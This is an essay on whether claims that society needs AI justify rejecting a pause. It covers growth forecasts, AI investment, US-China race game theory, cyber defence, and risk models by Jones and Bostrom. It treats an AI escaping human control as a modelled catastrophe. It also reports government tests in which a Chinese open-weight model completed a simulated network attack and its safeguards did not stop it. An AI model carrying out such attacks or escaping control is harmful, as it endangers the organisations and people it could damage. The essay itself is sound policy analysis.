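Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, relies on a forecast far above even Goldman's. People who favour a pause often say that they support technology and growth in general and are making an exception for one dangerous case. Barnett replies that stopping AI will eventually mean stopping nearly all growth. Simple growth models imply that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates roughly tenfold or more. If these models are right, AI will in time be behind almost all innovation and almost every rise in living standards. On this view, pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies as well.

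Growth is so high in these models because workers are no longer scarce. Today a country that doubles its machines doesn't double its output, because it has no more people to run them. If machines could do every job, including making more machines, output could grow as fast as the stock of machines. For example, if $100 worth of machines produces $100 of output a year, and the owners put $30 of that into new machines while $5 worth wears out, both the stock and output grow by 25% a year. Real economies would hit limits in energy, land and regulation, and the "weak links" Jones describes would slow growth for as long as some jobs still needed people.

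Even if Barnett's forecast is right, his conclusion doesn't follow from it alone, because AI may be responsible for nearly all growth without the *next* model being responsible for it. Firms could keep using existing models during a pause on training, and they may need many years to learn how to use them. One critic of Barnett's argument predicted that growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, because engineers would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. The same critic expected robots to replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause.

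Barnett does not believe the prediction about robots and points out that many pause proposals work by limiting the supply of advanced chips. Robot developers also need those chips, partly because they train robots in simulations that take a lot of computing. Barnett accepts that a shortage of data holds robotics back more than a shortage of chips does, so a pause would slow robotics less than it would slow language models.

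The critic has the stronger argument on whether growth would stop. Anthropic estimates that AI would raise productivity for a decade even if the models never improved. But 5% growth with today's AI is a bold forecast, since rich countries seldom grow by even 3%, and it doesn't answer Barnett's comparison between a world with a pause and a much richer one without. The electricity analogy is also stronger than it first seems, because in 1880 hardly anyone had electric power and nearly all of its benefits lay ahead. If AI is at a similar stage, existing models may deliver only a small part of what later ones would.

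The size of the benefits lost or postponed by a delay depends on how much AI would raise growth. If a two-year pause began just before growth would have jumped from 3% to 25% a year, income in any year after the pause would be about a third lower than without it, though people would reach each level of income less than two years late. If AI added only half a percentage point to growth, the same pause would leave income about 1% lower. Barnett's case against a short pause is therefore strong if AI is about to transform the economy, but rather weak if Acemoglu is even roughly right. On either view, people would lose much more from a permanent stop.

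### Leaning on the spending

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited a newspaper report that AI-related investment accounted for half of American GDP growth. He wrote that a reversal would risk a recession and that the country could not afford to go backwards. His argument depends on how much companies are spending to build AI, not on what AI can do.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. By late 2026, companies were borrowing much of the money. The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, over twice as much as in 2025 and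 around 8% of all bonds from financially sound corporations, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said that AI investment was also helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected, as EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports.

Figures like Furman's are easy to misread because his category includes every kind of computer and software, and because the United States imports many of the chips, which add to other countries' output instead of its own. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, so other industries would have grown faster. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) likewise suggests that AI's demand for capital may be pushing up interest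 rates around the world.

AI investment adds to growth only in years when it rises. In an economy that produces 1,000, a rise in AI investment from 40 to 50 adds one percentage point to that year's growth. If investment then stays at 50, it adds nothing the next year, though builders and chip makers are as busy as before. If it drops back to 40, it takes a point away. To keep adding to growth, companies would have to raise their spending every year, and at some point they will stop increasing it, whether or not a government restricts AI.

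This is dependence in the sense defined earlier, but the economy depends on the building work and hardly at all on what is built. House-building similarly employed a large part of Ireland's workforce before 2008, and its collapse helped cause a deep recession. The recession showed that the country relied heavily on building houses, but not that people needed the houses, some of which stood empty for years. AI is far more useful than an empty house, but the evidence for that has to come from what people do with it. Spending on data centres shows at most that investors expect AI to be useful.

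Still, a recession caused by a pause would hurt people whatever the reason for the pause, so the claim deserves an answer. Governments and central banks can normally make up for lost demand by spending more or cutting interest rates. Both would have been harder if AI investment had stopped suddenly in late 2026. The Bank of England reported that public debt was rising around the world, which leaves governments less able to respond to shocks, and that expensive energy was keeping inflation and interest rates up.

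The Bank's main warning, however, is about the boom itself. It describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Disappointing profits could start that trouble even without new regulation. If the sums at stake keep growing, an end to the boom in 2028 would do more damage than one in 2026. The argument that a slowdown would do too much economic damage, which could be used to defend any bubble, would therefore get stronger each year that people act on it.

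The risk of a downturn also depends on the restriction. A sudden ban on new data centres would cut investment directly. A pause on training might do so indirectly, if investors decided that companies would need fewer chips and sold their shares. Audits or a two-month review before release would leave most building plans unchanged, and the EU's high-risk rules would barely affect them. A government worried about demand could announce limits well in advance and let projects already under way finish, which would spread any fall in investment over several years.

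## The claim that national security needs AI

A country that adopts AI late may be poorer for a while but can still catch up. The national security argument is that a country that falls behind militarily may not be able to. Military strength is relative, so if one country pauses and its rival does not, the rival could gain a permanent military, economic or cyber advantage. The United States built the hydrogen bomb on much the same reasoning.

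The argument is strongest if AI can do AI research. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another when it builds a system that designs better successors than people can. Those successors design better ones still, so its lead grows every month. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), some analysts fear that the leader might then learn to find and destroy the other side's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would make the follower's nuclear weapons useless, and the leader could then forbid the follower to catch up.

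Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. Rendall and colleagues also cite James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if the attacker had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. It takes less speculation to claim that a country with worse AI might lose more battles and more secrets. That is a good reason to want better AI, but countries can recover from such losses.

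### What Washington and Beijing say

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects official versions of the claim. An executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House called the AI Action Plan that followed in July *Winning the Race*. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. Companies also make the claim; OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and that AI laws passed by individual states could undermine national security.

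Amodei accepts the danger but still calls for a slowdown. In his September 2026 essay, he warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). He also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. If such restrictions hold China back, the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

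Chinese leaders have long made their own version of the claim. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology while warning of unprecedented risks. China's ambassador to the United Nations complained in 2023 that "a certain developed country" was obstructing other countries' technology to preserve its own hegemony. In this version, the main threat is that a rival will hold China back, rather than attack it with AI, so developing AI at home is a matter of independence. American chip controls, though meant to protect the United States, support this argument.

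Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that AI was the strategic high ground in the competition between major powers. On 2 December 2026, he spoke in Hong Kong at an AI governance forum that three universities had organised (Xie 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*). "Development is paramount," he said (*South China Morning Post*, quoted in Kanchwala 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). He was rejecting the slowdown that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked for, and argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry.

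But Gao made an exception for systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and these are close to the systems Amodei most wants to slow. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If Xue is right, regulators cannot easily restrict only the systems Gao has in mind.

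### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the American policy of giving up safety rules now in the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security. He argues that this policy makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer on balance.

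Abiri argues against a lasting lead by pointing to how quickly the gap narrowed. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri explains that training gets cheaper, researchers change jobs, and many developers publish their models for anyone to copy.

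More recent figures are harder to interpret. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed". *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These figures can't all come from the same scale, because Bloomberg's gap had averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year.

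Percentage scores are also a poor guide to how many months one model trails another, since scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. The model scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, the model had appeared only two months behind.

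The gap between American and Chinese AI models, measured in months, has not shrunk sharply. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and listed export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers. American private investment had reached $285.9 billion a year, compared with China's $12.4 billion, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), which adds that China's figure excludes large state funds.

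Abiri is right that rivals soon match any particular model, but a defender of racing can reasonably reply that a country that always stays months ahead still has a lasting lead. If AI speeds up its own development, a seven-month lead may also matter more than it does today.

How much of its lead a country would lose by pausing AI development depends on the length of the pause. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If every American developer stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers continued at the same speed, the Americans would lose about a fifth of a seven-month lead. If they stopped for two years, they would lose more than three times the whole lead. The actual loss might be smaller, because copying the frontier is easier than advancing it, and Chinese developers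 would have less to copy. Even so, the security argument is much stronger against a long pause by one country than against a short one.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that good rules can speed companies up. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut their approval time by 40%. American drug regulators used to take 26.6 months to review a new drug and now take about ten. These examples show that regulators can work faster, but not that companies would be slower without review. Some of Abiri's other evidence is less relevant, such as a survey in which investors wanted clear rules for digital assets.

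Abiri also points out that China regulates AI. In 2023, Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months while they assessed its security, though most leading Chinese models later got through in weeks, once the paperwork was standard. The Baidu example fairly answers the claim that Chinese companies face no rules, but it also helps the other side, because six months is nearly the whole average gap between the two countries. None of Abiri's examples applies to a pause, which is supposed to cause delay, so his case supports audits and reporting rules but has little bearing on stopping.

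The third assumption matters most, and Abiri tests it against three kinds of danger. Without rules, AI would soon make cyberattacks and disinformation easier. Later it would help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually states might race to build systems that nobody could control. A defender of racing would reply that the first two dangers also come from foreign AI, which American rules do not reach. The reply has some force, but it fails for the third danger, because building AI first does not protect a country that loses control of it.

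### When racing is the best reply

A simple game shows why that matters. Two rival states, A and B, each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs in the table are invented, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −10, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −10 | −4, −4 |

Suppose two states, A and B, must each choose between racing to develop AI and pausing. If B pauses, A gets a payoff of 6 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −4 by racing and −10 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause is not enough to escape it, because each state gains by breaking its promise. The states would need inspections, or penalties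 large enough to make cheating unattractive.

In this game, a state that races alone wins and faces no danger. Now suppose an AI that escaped human control would do 80 units of harm to each state, whoever built it. The chance of such an escape is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. The second racer adds only five percentage points because the first may cause the disaster anyway. Each state then expects to lose 8 units if one races and 12 if both do.

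| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −18, −2 |
| **A races** | −2, −18 | −16, −16 |

A now does best to copy B. If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing and −2 by racing. If B races, A gets −18 by pausing and −16 by racing. Both states would keep an agreement to pause as long as each trusted the other to keep it.

With these numbers, a state's best choice depends on how much harm losing control would cause. If the harm is below 60, it should race whatever its rival does. Between 60 and 120, it should do what its rival does. Above 120, it should pause even if its rival races, because being behind is better than adding to the risk of catastrophe.

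*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller model of a moratorium on superintelligence. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1, and the harm from uncontrolled AI can exceed that. The other variables are how far ahead one state is, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how uncertain the technology is. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

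Their model contains the three situations above and a fourth that arises only when one state is ahead. The leader is confident of winning anyway and pauses for safety, while the follower sees a chance to overtake and races. Persuading the American government that AI is dangerous would not be enough then, because the follower would have to believe it too.

The two states are most tempted to race when they are evenly matched. This complicates Abiri's argument. A narrow gap makes a lead less valuable if rivals quickly catch up, but it also makes racing more tempting, because a little extra speed could decide who wins. A joint pause is easier when winning is worth less, and when there is some doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

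Pausing looks rather good in this model partly because the model assumes that a pause brings maximum safety, while a real one might leave many problems unsolved. Roussel and colleagues also concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, though they think the room is growing as more people worry about losing control of AI. Governments act on what they believe about the danger, so a government that thinks it is negligible will act as if it were in the first game, even if it is really in the second.

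Rendall and colleagues accept that a rival could end up ahead in an AI race, but add the risks of war and loss of control. A race gives commanders less time to decide and might tempt a state that is falling behind to let AI launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two states could each believe they would win a war. Fear of a first strike might make them attack sooner, even if no such strike was possible.

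War risk alone would not lead to a joint pause. If war risk lowered the payoff when both states race (the bottom right cell of the first table) from −4 to −12, a state that expected its rival to race would do better to pause and accept −10. But a state that expected its rival to pause would still race. Each would therefore try to convince the other that it would not pause, as in the game of chicken. Loss of control is different because it also lowers the payoff from racing alone.

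### AI for defending computers

Another version of the security claim, which does not depend on winning a race, is that defenders need strong AI to find and repair software vulnerabilities before attackers use them. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, about AI able to cripple governments and businesses: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

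That article was about Kimi K3, a Chinese model that in July 2026 beat leading American models in one kind of coding test and, in Axios' words, "all but erased" the American lead. It did much worse in hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, the best American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 attempts, and Kimi K3 never did.

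Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so a real company would be harder to attack. But Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

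This delay gives defenders time to use a new model before attackers can get one as good, which is a strong argument for giving defenders early access. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* points out that the American models best at hacking are closed, while the Chinese ones are free to download, so an attacker anywhere can use the Chinese models while many defenders cannot get the American ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that building a national model is a poor substitute, because a cheaper model lags behind what an adversary may have. A bank in Nairobi lacks access to the best existing AI, and faster progress in California would not by itself provide it.

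The argument also doesn't justify unlimited speed, because defenders need a head start long enough to make repairs. Suppose a hospital needs five months to find, test and install fixes for every flaw that a new model can detect. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, the hospital is safe. If everyone develops AI twice as fast and the delay shrinks to three months, the hospital is still vulnerable when attackers get the model, even though its own AI has improved too.

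The defensive argument does count against a long pause by the United States alone. If Chinese developers kept releasing models, within months attackers could download AI as good as the defenders' own. A pause that bound both countries would leave defenders with today's best models and more time to repair old software. A limit on releasing the strongest models to the public would do the same, as long as hospitals, banks and software maintainers could use them first.

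### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between the United States and China is partly caused by talk about it. Americans who believe that China is racing to build superintelligence demand that America race too, and Chinese leaders who hear this have more reason to do the same. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it.

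The second game shows how this could happen. If A is unsure what B will do, then with those payoffs it should pause if it thinks the chance that B will race is below 50%, and race if it thinks the chance is higher. A few alarming speeches could raise A's estimate from 40% to 60%, and A would then race even though nothing about B had changed. B would see this and race too, and the speeches would seem to have been right. In the first game, such speeches would make no difference, because both states would race anyway.

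The best objection is that an American pause could be dangerous even if China does not intend to race. Chinese companies are only months behind, they compete with one another for customers, and they would keep improving their models even if politicians stopped talking about a race. In 2018, well before the present alarm in Washington, Xi also called for China to take the lead in AI. A government that ignored this rivalry would be taking a real risk.

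I think Ó hÉigeartaigh is still right about something important.

A joint pause depends on whether China would slow down if America did too, and the objection shows only that Chinese companies would stay close behind. After Xi and Trump met in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, but Kanchwala reports that the status of both is unclear. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed that the two countries start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Such reports would give each government some evidence about the other besides its speeches, though they would not verify a pause.

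## How much risk a needed benefit can justify

Even if all four premises of a necessity claim against a pause are true, a careful government still has to weigh the relief the pause would delay against the danger it would reduce.

### A break-even rule

A pause of d years is worth its cost when

Δp × V > d × b

Here Δp is how much the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe, V is the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, and b is the benefit people forgo in each year of the pause. If V is 30 years of output, b is 3% of a year's output and the pause lasts one year, Δp must exceed 0.03/30, or 0.1 percentage points. If b is 10%, Δp must exceed 0.33 points. So even a benefit worth a tenth of a year's output doesn't rule out a one-year pause if the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 300.

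Thirty years is a low figure for V. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. Output per person is about $85,000 a year, so a life is worth nearly 120 years of output per person. Using that value for V lowers the thresholds to about a quarter of those above. This calculation counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending against catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations.

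The rule leaves out several factors. Discounting future years lowers V, which raises the threshold. If AI would prevent deaths, b is larger than an estimate that counts only output. If a rival keeps developing AI during the pause, Δp may be close to zero, or negative if the rival is less careful.

The rule also assumes that people lose the benefit only while the pause lasts. That fits a care robot that arrives a year late, but not AI that speeds up growth, because then the pause leaves every later year poorer too. If output is 3% lower in each of the next 30 years, a one-year pause costs 0.9 of a year's output, and Δp must exceed 3 points instead of 0.1. (At Jones's value of life, it must exceed about 0.8 points.)

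Nobody has measured Δp, which depends on how much safety researchers could do with the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that can move computing power from customers and new models into safety research. In the main scenario, which uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if the lab goes at full speed. If the lab does safety research first and develops stronger models afterwards, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got over five years. By the break-even rule, that trade is worthwhile. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in this scenario, no policy can hold the risk to around 1% a month without the stronger models arriving more than a year late, by which time a rival may have caught up.

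In Gan's scenario, the harm also depends on how urgent the need for AI is. Over the first two years, customers lose all access to the AI because the lab uses their computing power for safety work. An ordinary training pause would let them keep that access.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The break-even rule treats a lost tenth of output as equally bad for a rich country and a poor one. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does better. (This is the same Jones whose model of shrinking populations came up under ageing.) A planner chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a chance δ of human extinction each year. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c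 for ever. The planner maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, and death counts as zero. Running the AI for one more year costs δ × u(c) in expected loss of life. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The planner should therefore stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

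With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar. The value of a year of life is then 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's. To reach 10, log c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

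With a risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter of what it was. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's. The planner stops at that point, after 4.5 years, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and the planner should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both rates "completely made up", so the results are no guide to what risk to take in 2026. But they show how much depends on two numbers that people rarely mention when they argue about a pause. Most economists favour a risk aversion above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that a planner with that level of risk aversion would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost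 completely safe.

### What a crisis changes

A crisis makes people poorer, so extra consumption is worth more to them and they should accept more risk to get it. Jones does not work out this case, but the same formula covers it. Suppose consumption first falls by 20%. The planner should still stop when consumption reaches 1.57 times today's level, but the economy now starts from 0.8 and takes longer to get there. Each cell below gives how long the planner should run the AI and the total risk of extinction. The middle column follows Jones, and the right-hand column is a new calculation.

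| Yearly risk and utility | From today's consumption | After a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, logarithmic | 40 years, 33% | 42 years, 34% |
| 1%, risk aversion 2 | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 6.8 years, 6.5% |
| 2%, logarithmic | never start | never start |
| 2%, risk aversion 2 | never start | 0.7 years, 1.4% |

A fall of 20% would be a depression, and in the second row it raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points. In the bottom row, it changes the answer from refusal to brief acceptance. These results partly support people who argue from necessity. But the risk still matters, and a government that would have refused a 10% chance of extinction in good times should still refuse it.

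The calculation also favors AI, because it assumes consumption stays down unless AI raises it. If the economy would recover within three years anyway, the planner has much less reason to take the risk.

Ageing is a different sort of crisis, because the OECD projects that output per person will keep rising, only more slowly. Jones's simple model has no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds 2% annual growth from other sources, and in one case this shortens the period for which running AI is justified from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer starts running AI. A country whose other growth has stopped, which is roughly how Andreessen sees the rich world, therefore has a better reason to take risks with AI than one that is growing normally.

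Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would otherwise bring 30% growth. In most cases the pause causes a net loss of around 0.4% of the value of the future, though in the most favourable case it gains 3.3%. Reducing risk is therefore not always enough to justify a pause, at least if AI is about to make everyone much richer.

### The cost of delay in lives

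In a second model, Jones considers a one-time risk of extinction at launch, after which growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. If AI only makes people richer, a planner with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite consumption would raise that limit only to about 7%, since there is a ceiling on how much wellbeing money can bring. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, so they can justify a large risk of extinction.

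These limits apply to a choice between having AI now and never having it. A pause only delays AI, and Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety work is still lowering the risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk by this measure would be 33%.

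Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Waiting helps until the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m₁ the chance with it, and r the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If it falls by only 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, and if it falls by 1% a year there is no point in waiting. Long delays make sense mainly when the starting risk is very high and safety research makes steady but unspectacular progress.

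The case for haste rests on the number of people who die every day, which Bostrom puts at 170,000. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of humanity. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year pause has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than die because of the delay. If it would have saved only one in ten, because cures must be tested and manufactured, a reduction of about 0.08 percentage points is enough.

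Bostrom's model overstates how deadly waiting is. It assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, a rate chosen to give an average of 40 remaining years. The real rate is about a third of that because most people alive are still fairly young. Putting the real rate into the formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but the wait would still be years rather than months.

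Bostrom does not oppose every pause. Researchers will probably learn most about a system's safety once they have it to study, so the best plan in many of the models is to reach the capability quickly and then wait a few months or years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An early pause might achieve little and make people less willing to accept a later one. It might also push the work towards less careful countries or into military programmes. Bostrom adds that the models do not by themselves support any policy.

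### Whose lives count

The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that it counts only people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström presses this objection, pointing out that Bostrom's earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the future. He adds that most people now alive care about more than how long and how pleasantly they themselves live. Many would mind very much if humanity ended, even if that happened after they died.

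In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that this was not his all-things-considered view, but one part of it that deserved its own analysis. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. That is true, but a government can spend little on future generations and still care whether they exist.

The choice greatly affects how long a pause should last. Suppose only humanity's survival counted, and other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. If the risk from launching AI started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be 29 years instead of Bostrom's eight months, and the risk at launch would still be about 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two dangers and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble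 for humanity.

Waiting may also be less safe than it looks. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that if dangerous technology already exists, faster progress can lower the total risk, because it brings protective inventions sooner and makes people rich enough to pay for safety. This is a good argument against general stagnation, but a weaker one against a pause on frontier AI that lets other research continue, unless that research has come to depend on better AI.

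Averages also leave out conflicts between people's interests. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from haste and the least to lose, and Jones finds that people who consume little should accept more risk than the rich. The claim that society needs AI therefore has some force when made on their behalf. But a launch would expose everyone to the same danger, and Häggström thinks it should require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that they would give it, and expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand-year life.

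## How feeling dependent on a technology changes judgements of its risk

The break-even rule for a pause treats benefit and danger separately. If society needs AI more than people thought, it loses more by waiting, but AI is no less likely to cause a catastrophe. But people who hear that a technology is badly needed may also come to think it is safer, which gives them a second reason not to restrict it.

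Psychologists have also studied people who doubt a danger because they dislike its remedy, trust an authority because they depend on it, or come to like whatever seems settled. Each of these tendencies could make the claim that society needs AI more persuasive than it deserves. But the original experiments were about power stations, floods and speed limits, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

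### Benefits that make a technology look safer

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of activities such as flying and driving with their benefits. Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk from a technology twice as beneficial. People also seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose than from those imposed on them. But accident statistics show the risks people live with, whether or not they know about them or would have agreed to them. It is also sensible to accept more danger for a larger benefit, and people can do so without misjudging the danger.

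Later surveys found that people rate useful things as less risky. Actual risks and benefits should not follow this pattern, because societies tend to forbid things that are both dangerous and useless. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked the pattern to people's general feelings, finding that those who liked an activity judged its benefits high and its risks low. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people use this feeling as a shortcut when judging either risks or benefits.

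To test the idea, they asked 219 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read short texts describing the technologies as high in risk, low in risk, high in benefit or low in benefit, and rated the technologies again. Each text covered only risk or only benefit, but students tended to change their ratings of both. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, they lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02.

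The high-benefit text on nuclear power came close to claiming that society needs it. Students read that nuclear power could meet a growing society's demand for electricity without imported oil and would contribute greatly to prosperity. Those who read the high-benefit texts generally saw less risk afterwards, though many did not. Across all the texts, only half of the attempts to shift a particular rating succeeded. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

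*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample, 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, and found the same effect. High-benefit texts lowered perceived risk by an average of 0.62 points out of ten. Neither experiment had a group that read nothing, so some of that fall may come from rating the risk twice. People who read the low-benefit texts also lowered their risk ratings, by 0.14 points, so the difference between the two messages was about half a point. That could matter to someone undecided about a restriction, but it would hardly calm someone who is frightened.

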